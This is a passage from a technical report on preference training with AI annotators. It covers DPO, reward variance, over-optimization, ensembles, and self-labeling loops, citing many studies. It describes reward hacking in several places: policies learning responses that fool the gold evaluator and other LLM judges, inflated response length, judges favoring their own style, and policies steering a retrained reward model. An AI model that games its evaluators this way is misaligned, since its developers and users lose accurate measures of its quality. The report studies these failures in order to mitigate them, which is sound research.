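Both studies found that test accuracy was a poor guide to which judges train better policies, but they differed on which ones do. One possible reason is that judges train better policies when they work the way the gold evaluator does. In the March study, the gold evaluator reasoned in writing, and the successful judges had first learned to imitate that reasoning, a step Liu and colleagues found essential. In the October study, the gold evaluator gave only verdicts, and so did the successful judges. Neither study tested this explanation.

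The March study also gives strong reason to distrust high gold ratings. Its best-rated policies had learned to write responses that fooled the gold evaluator, and these responses also fooled other LLM judges. On a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a policy built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

### One reward model, offline and online

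If the changing responses are part of the problem, it should matter whether the annotator labels responses once before training or repeatedly during it. Peng and colleagues, who built the WildReward models from users' reactions to chatbots, ran DPO both ways on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 20,000 prompts. In the offline run, WildReward scored four responses per prompt. In the online run, it scored eight new responses per prompt from the current policy. Both runs paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A third run used ArmoRM for online training.

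| Training | Average of six benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 33.1 | 55.7 |
| Offline, WildReward | 58.6 | 33.8 | 55.4 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 60.4 | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Online, WildReward | 62.6 | 41.3 | 63.5 |

Offline training brought almost no improvement, while online training with the same reward model raised the average by 4.5 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that as the policy changed, its responses stopped resembling those in the offline pairs. The online run also had twice as many responses to choose from, but Xiao and colleagues gained little from using more than five, so this probably explains only part of the difference.

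WildReward trained a better policy than ArmoRM, and both WildReward models were more accurate than ArmoRM on every reward model benchmark in the study except RewardBench. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, the larger WildReward model scored 69.7 and ArmoRM 55.8. Only the RewardBench scores, 86.0 for the larger WildReward model and 90.4 for ArmoRM, make this look like another case of the less accurate annotator training the better policy.

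### Reward variance

Accuracy records only whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses:

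Var[r(y)] = ½ · average of (r(y₁) − r(y₂))²

Suppose the policy gives answers A, B and D to the blue-sky prompt equally often. The reward model scores them 2.1, 0.9 and 2.4, so the variance is 0.42. A second reward model scores them 1.83, 1.71 and 1.86. It ranks them in the same order, so it is exactly as accurate, but the gaps are a tenth as wide and the variance is 0.0042. It may still score the endlessly repetitive answer H far below the others, but this doesn't affect the variance if the policy never writes H.

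When the variance is low, the policy's average reward hardly changes as its weights change, and the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount has a lower bound that grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 100, as in the example, raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast. The variance depends on what the policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

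Their experiments used ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
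|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each one, using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, mostly because the comparison included perfectly accurate reward models with low variance.

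High variance was not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the policy trained with the highest-variance model gained the most in that model's score but did not gain the most in true reward, because the model was too inaccurate.

### Which explanations apply to DPO

Reward variance can't explain the DPO results in the same way. Compressing a reward model's scores doesn't change the winner of any pair, so the two reward models in the blue-sky example would produce identical labels and, with ordinary DPO, identical policies. Variance could matter if the developer filters pairs by score gap or uses a loss that depends on the scores, such as reward model distillation. It can't explain the results of Raychev and colleagues, whose judges gave no scores.

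*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to DPO. It proves an upper bound on the size of a prompt's DPO gradient that depends on how much preferences vary between pairs of responses to that prompt. The policy can therefore learn little from a prompt whose responses are all about equally good. This result helps a developer choose prompts, but it is less useful for choosing an annotator, since a large gradient can also point in the wrong direction.

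The data better support a simpler explanation, that accuracy on the test set differs from accuracy on the policy's own responses. Of the three trained reward models in the table from Razin and colleagues, the one trained without the policy's responses is the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's responses. Training policies with reward models of this kind worked poorly. Among the trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But of the two, only accuracy affects ordinary DPO labels. The mismatched reward models in *RewardBench 2* and the weak offline result for WildReward also fit this explanation, though neither study measured accuracy on the policy's responses as training went on.

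The pattern of an annotator's errors matters too, as it did for the two annotators that each matched people on 75% of pairs. Raychev and colleagues show what one wrong label does to a DPO update. Let Δ be the log ratio of the truly better response minus that of the worse one. With the correct label, the loss on the pair is −log σ(βΔ), and with the wrong label it is −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of these two losses differ by exactly

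β · ∇Δ

where ∇Δ is the direction in which the policy's weights would have to move to widen the gap between the two responses. Errors on unrelated pairs push the weights in unrelated directions and partly cancel. If 100 such errors have gradients of equal size, their combined effect is only about 10 times that of a single error. But if all 100 errors favor the same opening line, they push in nearly the same direction, and the effect is closer to 100 times as large. A judge with 79% accuracy and scattered errors could therefore do less damage than one with 82% accuracy whose errors share a pattern.

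The identity is certain, but it is unknown whether it explains the advantage of answer-only judges. The team did not keep the data needed to compare the gradients of the two judges' errors. The judges also left different pairs for training, because a pair was kept only if a judge's verdicts in the two orders did not cancel out. Two policies that started out identical could therefore have learned from different pairs as well as different labels.

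## When training against a fixed annotator goes too far

Raychev and colleagues compared their policies at their peak ratings, so the comparison doesn't show what happens after the peak. If training continues against the same annotator, the annotator's score usually keeps rising while independently measured quality falls. This is over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

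### A gold model in place of people

Tracking the decline with human raters would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, instead of human raters. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, and the team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

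With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve. α is the gain at d = 1, and β determines how quickly the added gain shrinks as d grows. This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the peak lies at

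d* = e^(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β · d*. The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The table shows the results for α = 1 and three made-up values of β.

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL divergence at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

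In the experiments, a single value of α fit proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore allowed more training before the decline and gave a higher peak. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves make the gold score decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that the proxy scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average by the gold score. The gold score therefore keeps rising, at half the rate of the proxy's. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data,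 the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### How far more labels extend the peak

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the number of labels, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt, kept the one the proxy scored highest, and found the number of samples that gave the best gold score.

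This peak score rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Their theory treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving farther from the starting policy can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range of K by at most log 10, or 2.3.

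The pattern also held when they reweighted responses by the exponential of the proxy's score, as DPO's ideal policy does. However, they did not train any policies, and log M fit the smallest proxy's results about as well as √(log M). Extra labels clearly have diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain.

### The same curve in direct alignment

Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO can over-optimize even though it does not query a reward model during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 existing comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policies' summaries against those in the dataset.

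For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most of the loosely constrained 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model did worst and moved farthest from its reference model, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The formula from the earlier study fit these results well when win rate replaced gold reward, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

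### Two causes of decline

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the proxy scored every response that the policy learned from, so its errors explain the decline. Offline DPO has a second possible cause, the lack of any direct constraint on responses outside the dataset. Suppose the only pair for the blue-sky prompt is A over C, and training could lead to either of two policies:

| | Probability of A | Probability of C | Probability of all other responses |
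|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| First policy | 8% | 1% | 91% |
| Second policy | 0.8% | 0.1% | 99.1% |

The reference model makes A twice as likely as C, and both policies make A eight times as likely as C. The DPO loss depends only on this change in the ratio, so both policies have the same loss. But the second policy has moved nearly all its probability to unlabeled responses.

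Rafailov and colleagues used an existing dataset, so their results show that this kind of decline can occur without an AI annotator. The results don't completely rule out bad labels as the cause, because human labels contain errors too, and GPT-4's preferences may differ from the human raters'.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test, also on Reddit summaries, in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. The same gold reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the trained policies, so every label was correct by the judge's standard. With β = 0.01, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO still peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse.

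They trace the problem to the way DPO limits KL divergence. Let ρ be the log ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Early in training, when ρ is small, the loss on a pair is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) · ρ + (β²/8) · ρ²

The second term pushes the policy toward the chosen response, and the third limits how far it moves. If both responses come from the current policy, the third term has the same average effect as a KL penalty. If they come from the reference model, this is true only while the policy is close to that model. Once the policy has moved away, the third term can lower the probability of both responses in the pair, which shifts probability to responses outside the data.

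### What fresh labels change

Labeling new responses during training addresses the second cause. If the policy drifts toward a strange kind of answer, such answers soon appear in pairs and the annotator labels them.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, compared online and offline training using Google's PaLM 2 models. At each step of online training, a policy of the smallest size wrote two responses per prompt, and a large model chose between them. As judged by Gemini Pro, Reddit summaries from offline DPO, which used existing human labels, got sharply worse around step 3,500, while those from online DPO kept improving. Human raters then compared the best version of each policy and preferred the online one in 64% of comparisons and the offline one in 8%, with the rest ties. Online training had a similar advantage with IPO and SLiC.

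But the two runs also used different annotators, and this mattered a great deal. The table shows how often the online policy beat the offline one with annotators of different sizes, again as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Annotator for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy | 36% |
| PaLM 2 S | 47% |
| PaLM 2 L | 82% |

Fresh responses did not make up for a weak annotator. The disadvantage may be smaller than it appears in the first row, because human raters gave the policy trained this way an average score of 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO.

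Online training can also make an annotator's errors more harmful. Suppose an annotator wrongly prefers answers that mention Mars, and 2% of the policy's early answers do. About 4% of the pairs then contain one answer that mentions Mars and one that doesn't, so the error can affect few labels. If the policy learns to mention Mars in 30% of its answers, the share of such pairs grows to 42%, while in an offline dataset it would stay at 4%.

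Two results from the PaLM 2 study fit this concern. The online policy wrote significantly longer responses, although raters also preferred them to other policies' responses of the same length. When Guo and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the annotator for online DPO, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on the LLM judge's labels. They suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy's responses changed. Tang and colleagues found that online training can also over-optimize, though its performance declined less than that of offline training.

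### Stronger regularization and early stopping

Raising DPO's β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a stronger KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

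A better constraint may do more against the freedom that offline DPO leaves. Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with four variants:

- RPO adds a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response.
- Length-DPO adds a penalty for length.
- χPO adds a second divergence penalty, which grows faster than KL when a response becomes much more likely than under the reference model.
- IS-DPO, their own method, multiplies each pair's loss by the product of its two probability ratios, π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) and π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻), up to a maximum.

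IS-DPO approximates training on the current policy's responses without generating new ones. As the policy moves away from the old responses, their weights shrink, so training gradually stops. On the summaries with β = 0.01, only χPO and IS-DPO avoided the decline, and IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30.

The next table shows results at the more common β = 0.05. The first two columns give win rates against the chosen responses in a dialogue dataset, and the last two show benchmark results after training on UltraFeedback.

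| Method | Dialogue, reward model as judge | Dialogue, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| Length-DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every measure, by about 3 points on dialogue and much less on the benchmarks. χPO protected against the decline under a weak constraint but gave mixed results here. The length penalty improved results when the reward model judged them but lowered them by 13 points when GPT-4 did, so whether a developer adopts it could depend on the evaluator used. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a length penalty did not prevent over-optimization.

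Early stopping takes little extra compute but requires a way to recognize the peak. The annotator's score doesn't help because it can keep rising past the peak. The training loss is little better. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on labeled pairs was strongly related to the win rate.

A developer therefore needs an evaluator whose errors differ from the annotator's, and has to use it throughout training. A fixed stopping point is unlikely to work for every run. Some Pythia runs peaked after about 23,000 pairs, while the offline PaLM 2 run dropped sharply only after about 450,000.

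### Ensembles and pessimism

Another remedy is to score each response with an ensemble of annotators. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two are pessimistic, since they lower a response's score when the annotators disagree.

Suppose three reward models score two of the blue-sky answers as follows, and the variance penalty has a weight of one half.

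| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate and simple | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| D, with extra paragraphs | 0.9, 2.4, 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

D has the highest average score, while both pessimistic rules select A. But if all three models overvalued length and scored D at 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, every rule would select D.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze this limit. If each of J annotators has an error variance of σ², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

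σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Four annotators cut the variance to a quarter if their errors are uncorrelated, but if the errors are correlated, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many annotators the developer adds. In one of their tests, four reward models reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of reward models would only match 1.8 independent ones. They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the annotators share, because such an error causes no disagreement.

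In the main comparison, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, and five annotators scored the answers to select one per problem. Selecting by average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty gave 10.8%, and using the best single annotator gave 7.5%. None of these differed from the result for averaging by more than chance could explain. Choosing a correct answer whenever one existed would have scored 36.7%. Averaging scored 2.8 percentage points higher than a typical single annotator and overstated the quality of the selected answers less.

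This is modest evidence for using ensembles, but it doesn't show that pessimism works better than a plain average. It comes from a single task on which only 3% of the model's answers were correct, and it tests selection among finished answers rather than training. A small DPO trial with three training runs was inconclusive. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier evidence that ensembles help more when their members already differ before reward-model training.

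The training objective can also be pessimistic. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) optimizes the policy for the worst reward function that is plausible given the preference data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the idea to DPO by training an ensemble of policies and giving each response the lowest of their implicit rewards.

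These objectives make the policy conservative where the data leave the reward uncertain. Like the pessimistic form of reward model distillation, they offer less protection against a bias shared by all the labels. Retraining the annotator on the policy's new responses could correct some shared errors, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains diminish with each round.

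## Loops in which annotator and policy shape each other

Many developers train in rounds, where each new policy generates the responses that are labeled in the next round. This creates an annotation loop, in which a model's outputs or judgments become training data for the next policy or annotator. Over-optimization can happen within a single run, but in a loop, a mistake in one round can also affect every later round. The table shows four such loops.

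| Loop | Steps in one round |
|---|---|
| Fixed annotator | The policy writes responses → the same annotator as before labels them → DPO trains the next policy |
| Self-labeling | The policy writes responses → the policy judges them → DPO trains the next policy, which is also the next judge |
| Retrained annotator | The policy writes responses → people or a stronger model label them → the labels train the next reward model → that reward model trains the next policy |
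| Shared data | Several models write or select text → people or models pick some of it → each model trains on a mixture that includes the others' text |

All four loops occur in realistic training, but the evidence of harm is uneven. Responses have grown much longer over several rounds with a fixed annotator. Self-labeling has improved models with up to 70 billion parameters and ruined one with 3 billion. The evidence against retrained annotators and shared data comes from theory and small experiments.

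### A fixed annotator and a moving reference

The effect of repeated rounds depends on the reference model. As *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes, developers who run DPO in rounds usually take the policy from one round as the reference model for the next. The ideal policy after round t is then

π_t(y) ∝ π_{t−1}(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)

and after T rounds with the same annotator it is

π_T(y) = π₀(y) · exp(T · r̂(y)/β) / Z

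where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Five rounds at β = 0.1 have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.02. If the developer keeps the original model π₀ as the reference, every round aims at the same policy, π₀ · exp(r̂/β) / Z, and extra rounds only bring training closer to it.

Suppose 10% of the policy's answers about the blue sky mention Mars, and the annotator gives those answers an undeserved bonus of 0.05. At β = 0.1, each round multiplies their odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

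| Rounds | Reference is the previous policy | Reference is the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 15.5% |

The KL divergence within each round shows little of how far the policy has drifted from the original model. In each of the first five rounds, the policy moves at most about 0.03 from its current reference model, but after five rounds its divergence from the original model is 0.69, more than five times the sum of the per-round divergences.

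Compounding can also reverse a trend. In the earlier sycophancy example, responses that agreed with the user usually lost, but a few persuasive ones scored well. At β = 1, agreement falls from 30% to 26% after one round and 25% after two. It then returns to 30% after four rounds and reaches 86% after ten, because the persuasive responses become more common in every round. A developer who stopped testing after the second round would conclude that sycophancy was declining.

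These figures assume labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. If the higher-scoring response is always preferred, the change in each round depends on how long training lasts. Moving the reference still resets every implicit reward to zero at the start of each round, so the policy is again pushed at full strength toward traits it has already learned.

Length is the clearest case in practice. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used a fixed reward model for three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without a length penalty, responses after the third round were almost three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-corrected win rate was far below the raw one. A penalty largely prevented the growth. Even with it, the reward model's average score for the policy's responses rose from −6.57 to −4.31 over the rounds, while the policy's average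 on six benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 68.7. *AIPO* (2024) reports that training over more rounds with fewer pairs in each gave better and more stable results but made the length problem worse.

The annotator's reward may keep rising after other measures level off. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), three rounds of DPO raised a model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.4% to 40.0%, then 42.2%, then 42.4%. SimPO and another DPO variant ended within half a point of that, but the paper's own method was still improving and reached 46.6%.

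### Policies that judge their own responses

A fixed annotator can't improve as the policy does. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed removing this limit by making the policy its own LLM judge. They hoped that a model that got better at following instructions would also get better at judging.

They began with Llama 2 70B, which they fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. Each round then went as follows:

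1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the policy wrote four responses to each.
2. The policy gave each response up to five points with a short justification. It did this three times, and the team averaged the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, unless they tied.
4. DPO trained the next policy on these pairs.

The paper describes three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuned starting model, so only two rounds used self-labeled pairs (3,964 and then 6,942).

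| Measure | Starting model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average response length, characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The policy became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging. Most of its skill came from the initial examples, which had raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The test used human-written responses, so it doesn't show how well the policy judged its own later responses.

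The win rates are hard to interpret because responses more than doubled in length and the win rates were not corrected for it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. However, in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, members of the team preferred later policies by a growing margin. The loop also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and determine when each round should stop.

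Self-labeling did little to improve mathematical and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge each reasoning step. It also describes an extension by other researchers in which the model evaluates its own judgments as well as its responses.

### When chosen and rejected responses become alike

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran self-labeling for four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B and found that the preference pairs became less informative. The policy wrote both responses, so the rejected ones improved along with the chosen ones. The gap between their GPT-4o mini scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

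The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this slows learning. With u as the gap in implicit reward, it is

−β · (1 − σ(u)) · (∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻))

The first bracket lies between 0 and 1. The second is the difference between the update that would make the chosen response more likely and the one that would make the rejected response more likely. For two paraphrases of the same blue-sky answer, these updates are nearly identical, so they almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses.

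The theorem doesn't give the size of the constant, so it can't predict when learning will stop. In the team's own experiment, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, from 6.0% before self-labeling to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%, although the team describes the result as a collapse. The theorem also leaves out a second problem, the extra labeling errors on close pairs.

Their remedy takes the rejected response from the past and the chosen one from the future:

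1. The current policy and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current policy scores all 14.
2. The current policy's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
4. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it takes its place.
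5. DPO trains the current policy on the improved pairs to produce the next policy.

Each round needs two DPO runs, so the team compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-labeling.

| Source of the pairs | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 8.8 |
| Current policy, with old rejected responses | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% | 13.4 |
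| Old rejected and future chosen responses | 2 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 14.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the old rejected responses, which fits the delta learning results. The benefit was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, whose length-corrected win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.7%.

In another test, the team replaced the policy's judgments with those of Auto-J, a separate judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version worked about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion version worked significantly better. Self-labeling saves the developer from finding a separate annotator, but it gave no advantage over a good one in this experiment.

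### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a more optimistic account. They prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model, with its influence shrinking exponentially. The proof depends on a particular reward, the log-probability that the policy already gives a response:

r_t(y) = log π_t(y)

With the current policy as the reference, the ideal update in this report's notation is

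π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Each round therefore makes likely responses more likely. If three responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and β = 1, the first response's probability rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. This happens whether the first response is the best of the three or a false one, such as the claim that the sky reflects the sea.

The theorem counts a prompt as a failure if the final policy gives its own likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most about

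(1 / (γδ√n)) · (1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2))

Here n is the number of pairs per round and T is the number of rounds. The starting model enters through κ₀, the average of 1/π₀(y*), where y* is that model's most likely response. A model that gives its most likely response a probability of 1% on every prompt has κ₀ = 100. The constant c is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one. As T grows, the term with κ₀ goes to zero.

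This bound guarantees that the policy becomes confident, but it includes no term for human preferences. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference.

The assumed reward also differs from the one in the self-rewarding experiments, where the policy wrote a justification and a score, and training used only which response won. Fu and colleagues instead use a regression loss that matches differences in log-probability. In the earlier blue-sky example, the accurate answer A had a log-probability of −62 under the policy, and the short, false answer C had −20. C would therefore win by 42 points under a log-probability reward, although a competent judge would choose A.

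The theory also fits long responses less well than short ones. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Even if this is the most likely response, c can be no larger than that, and n would have to exceed a billion before the bound became useful. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, where the most likely answer may often be the correct one.

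### When the judge gets worse with the policy

If the reward comes from the policy's own judgment, the effects of a poor start can grow instead of fading. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, using safety prompts and GPT-5 as the gold evaluator. Over three rounds of ordinary self-labeling, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.6% to 90.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell from 88.6% to 45.4% for Llama 3.2 3B.

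The small model's answers were almost as good as the others' at the start, but it was a weaker judge. Its judgments of its own answers matched GPT-5's 71.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. After three rounds, its agreement with GPT-5 had dropped to 44.4%.

To test whether poor judgment caused the decline, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the larger model's correct verdicts.

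| Initial verdicts that matched GPT-5's | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (none flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Bad labels would harm the policy even without a loop, so the team also ran a control with a frozen judge. Both versions shared the same first update. At 72.1% agreement, quality then fell by another 12.8 points when the policy judged itself and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. At 17.0% agreement, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. Most of the later damage therefore came from changes in the judge. At 72.1% agreement, the first round had lowered quality by only about half a point, so an early check would have found almost nothing wrong.

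The policy and the judge share their weights, so an update meant to improve answers also changes verdicts. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues identify the directions in weight space that most directly affect the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and halve each update's component along them. With this change, the 3-billion-parameter model ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still below its starting point. The larger models lost at most 0.3 points.

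These results concern one kind of task, and the agreement needed for improvement varied with the model. Still, they show that the same procedure can help one model and ruin another, depending on how well each model judges its own answers.

### Self-preference over several rounds

A judge's preference for its own style could also grow over repeated rounds of self-labeling. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning made models better at recognizing their own text and more inclined to favor it. No one seems to have measured this effect from round to round in self-labeling, so its size there is unknown.

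A simple model shows why a judge's bias toward text that the current policy is likely to produce could grow faster than other biases. Suppose the judge adds 0.05 · log π_t(y) to an otherwise accurate reward. At β = 0.1, each round multiplies the log-odds between two equally good responses by 1.5. If one response starts out twice as likely as the other, it is about 190 times as likely after five rounds. The fixed bonus for mentioning Mars multiplied the odds by only about 12 over five rounds, because it didn't increase as the policy changed.

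When the policy writes both responses, such a bonus would mainly reduce variety. It could do more harm when the judge compares new responses with old ones, as in Wang and colleagues' method, because the current policy's responses could win on style alone.

### Retraining the annotator on the policy's responses

A developer can try to keep the annotator accurate by retraining it on the policy's latest responses. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) give Llama 2 and Gemini as examples of models trained this way. They argue that the loop can still fail because the policy influences the data used to train the next reward model.

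In ordinary training, the developer treats the reward model as fixed while updating the policy. The full gradient of the policy's objective has a second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the steering term. It measures how a change in the policy would alter the retrained reward model. With both parts, the policy is in effect maximizing

r̂(y) + ḡ · I(y)

The influence of response y, I(y), is the shift in the reward model's weights if y counted slightly more in its training data. The vector ḡ is the direction of change in those weights that would most increase the policy's average reward. Their product is negative if training on y would lower the policy's scores.

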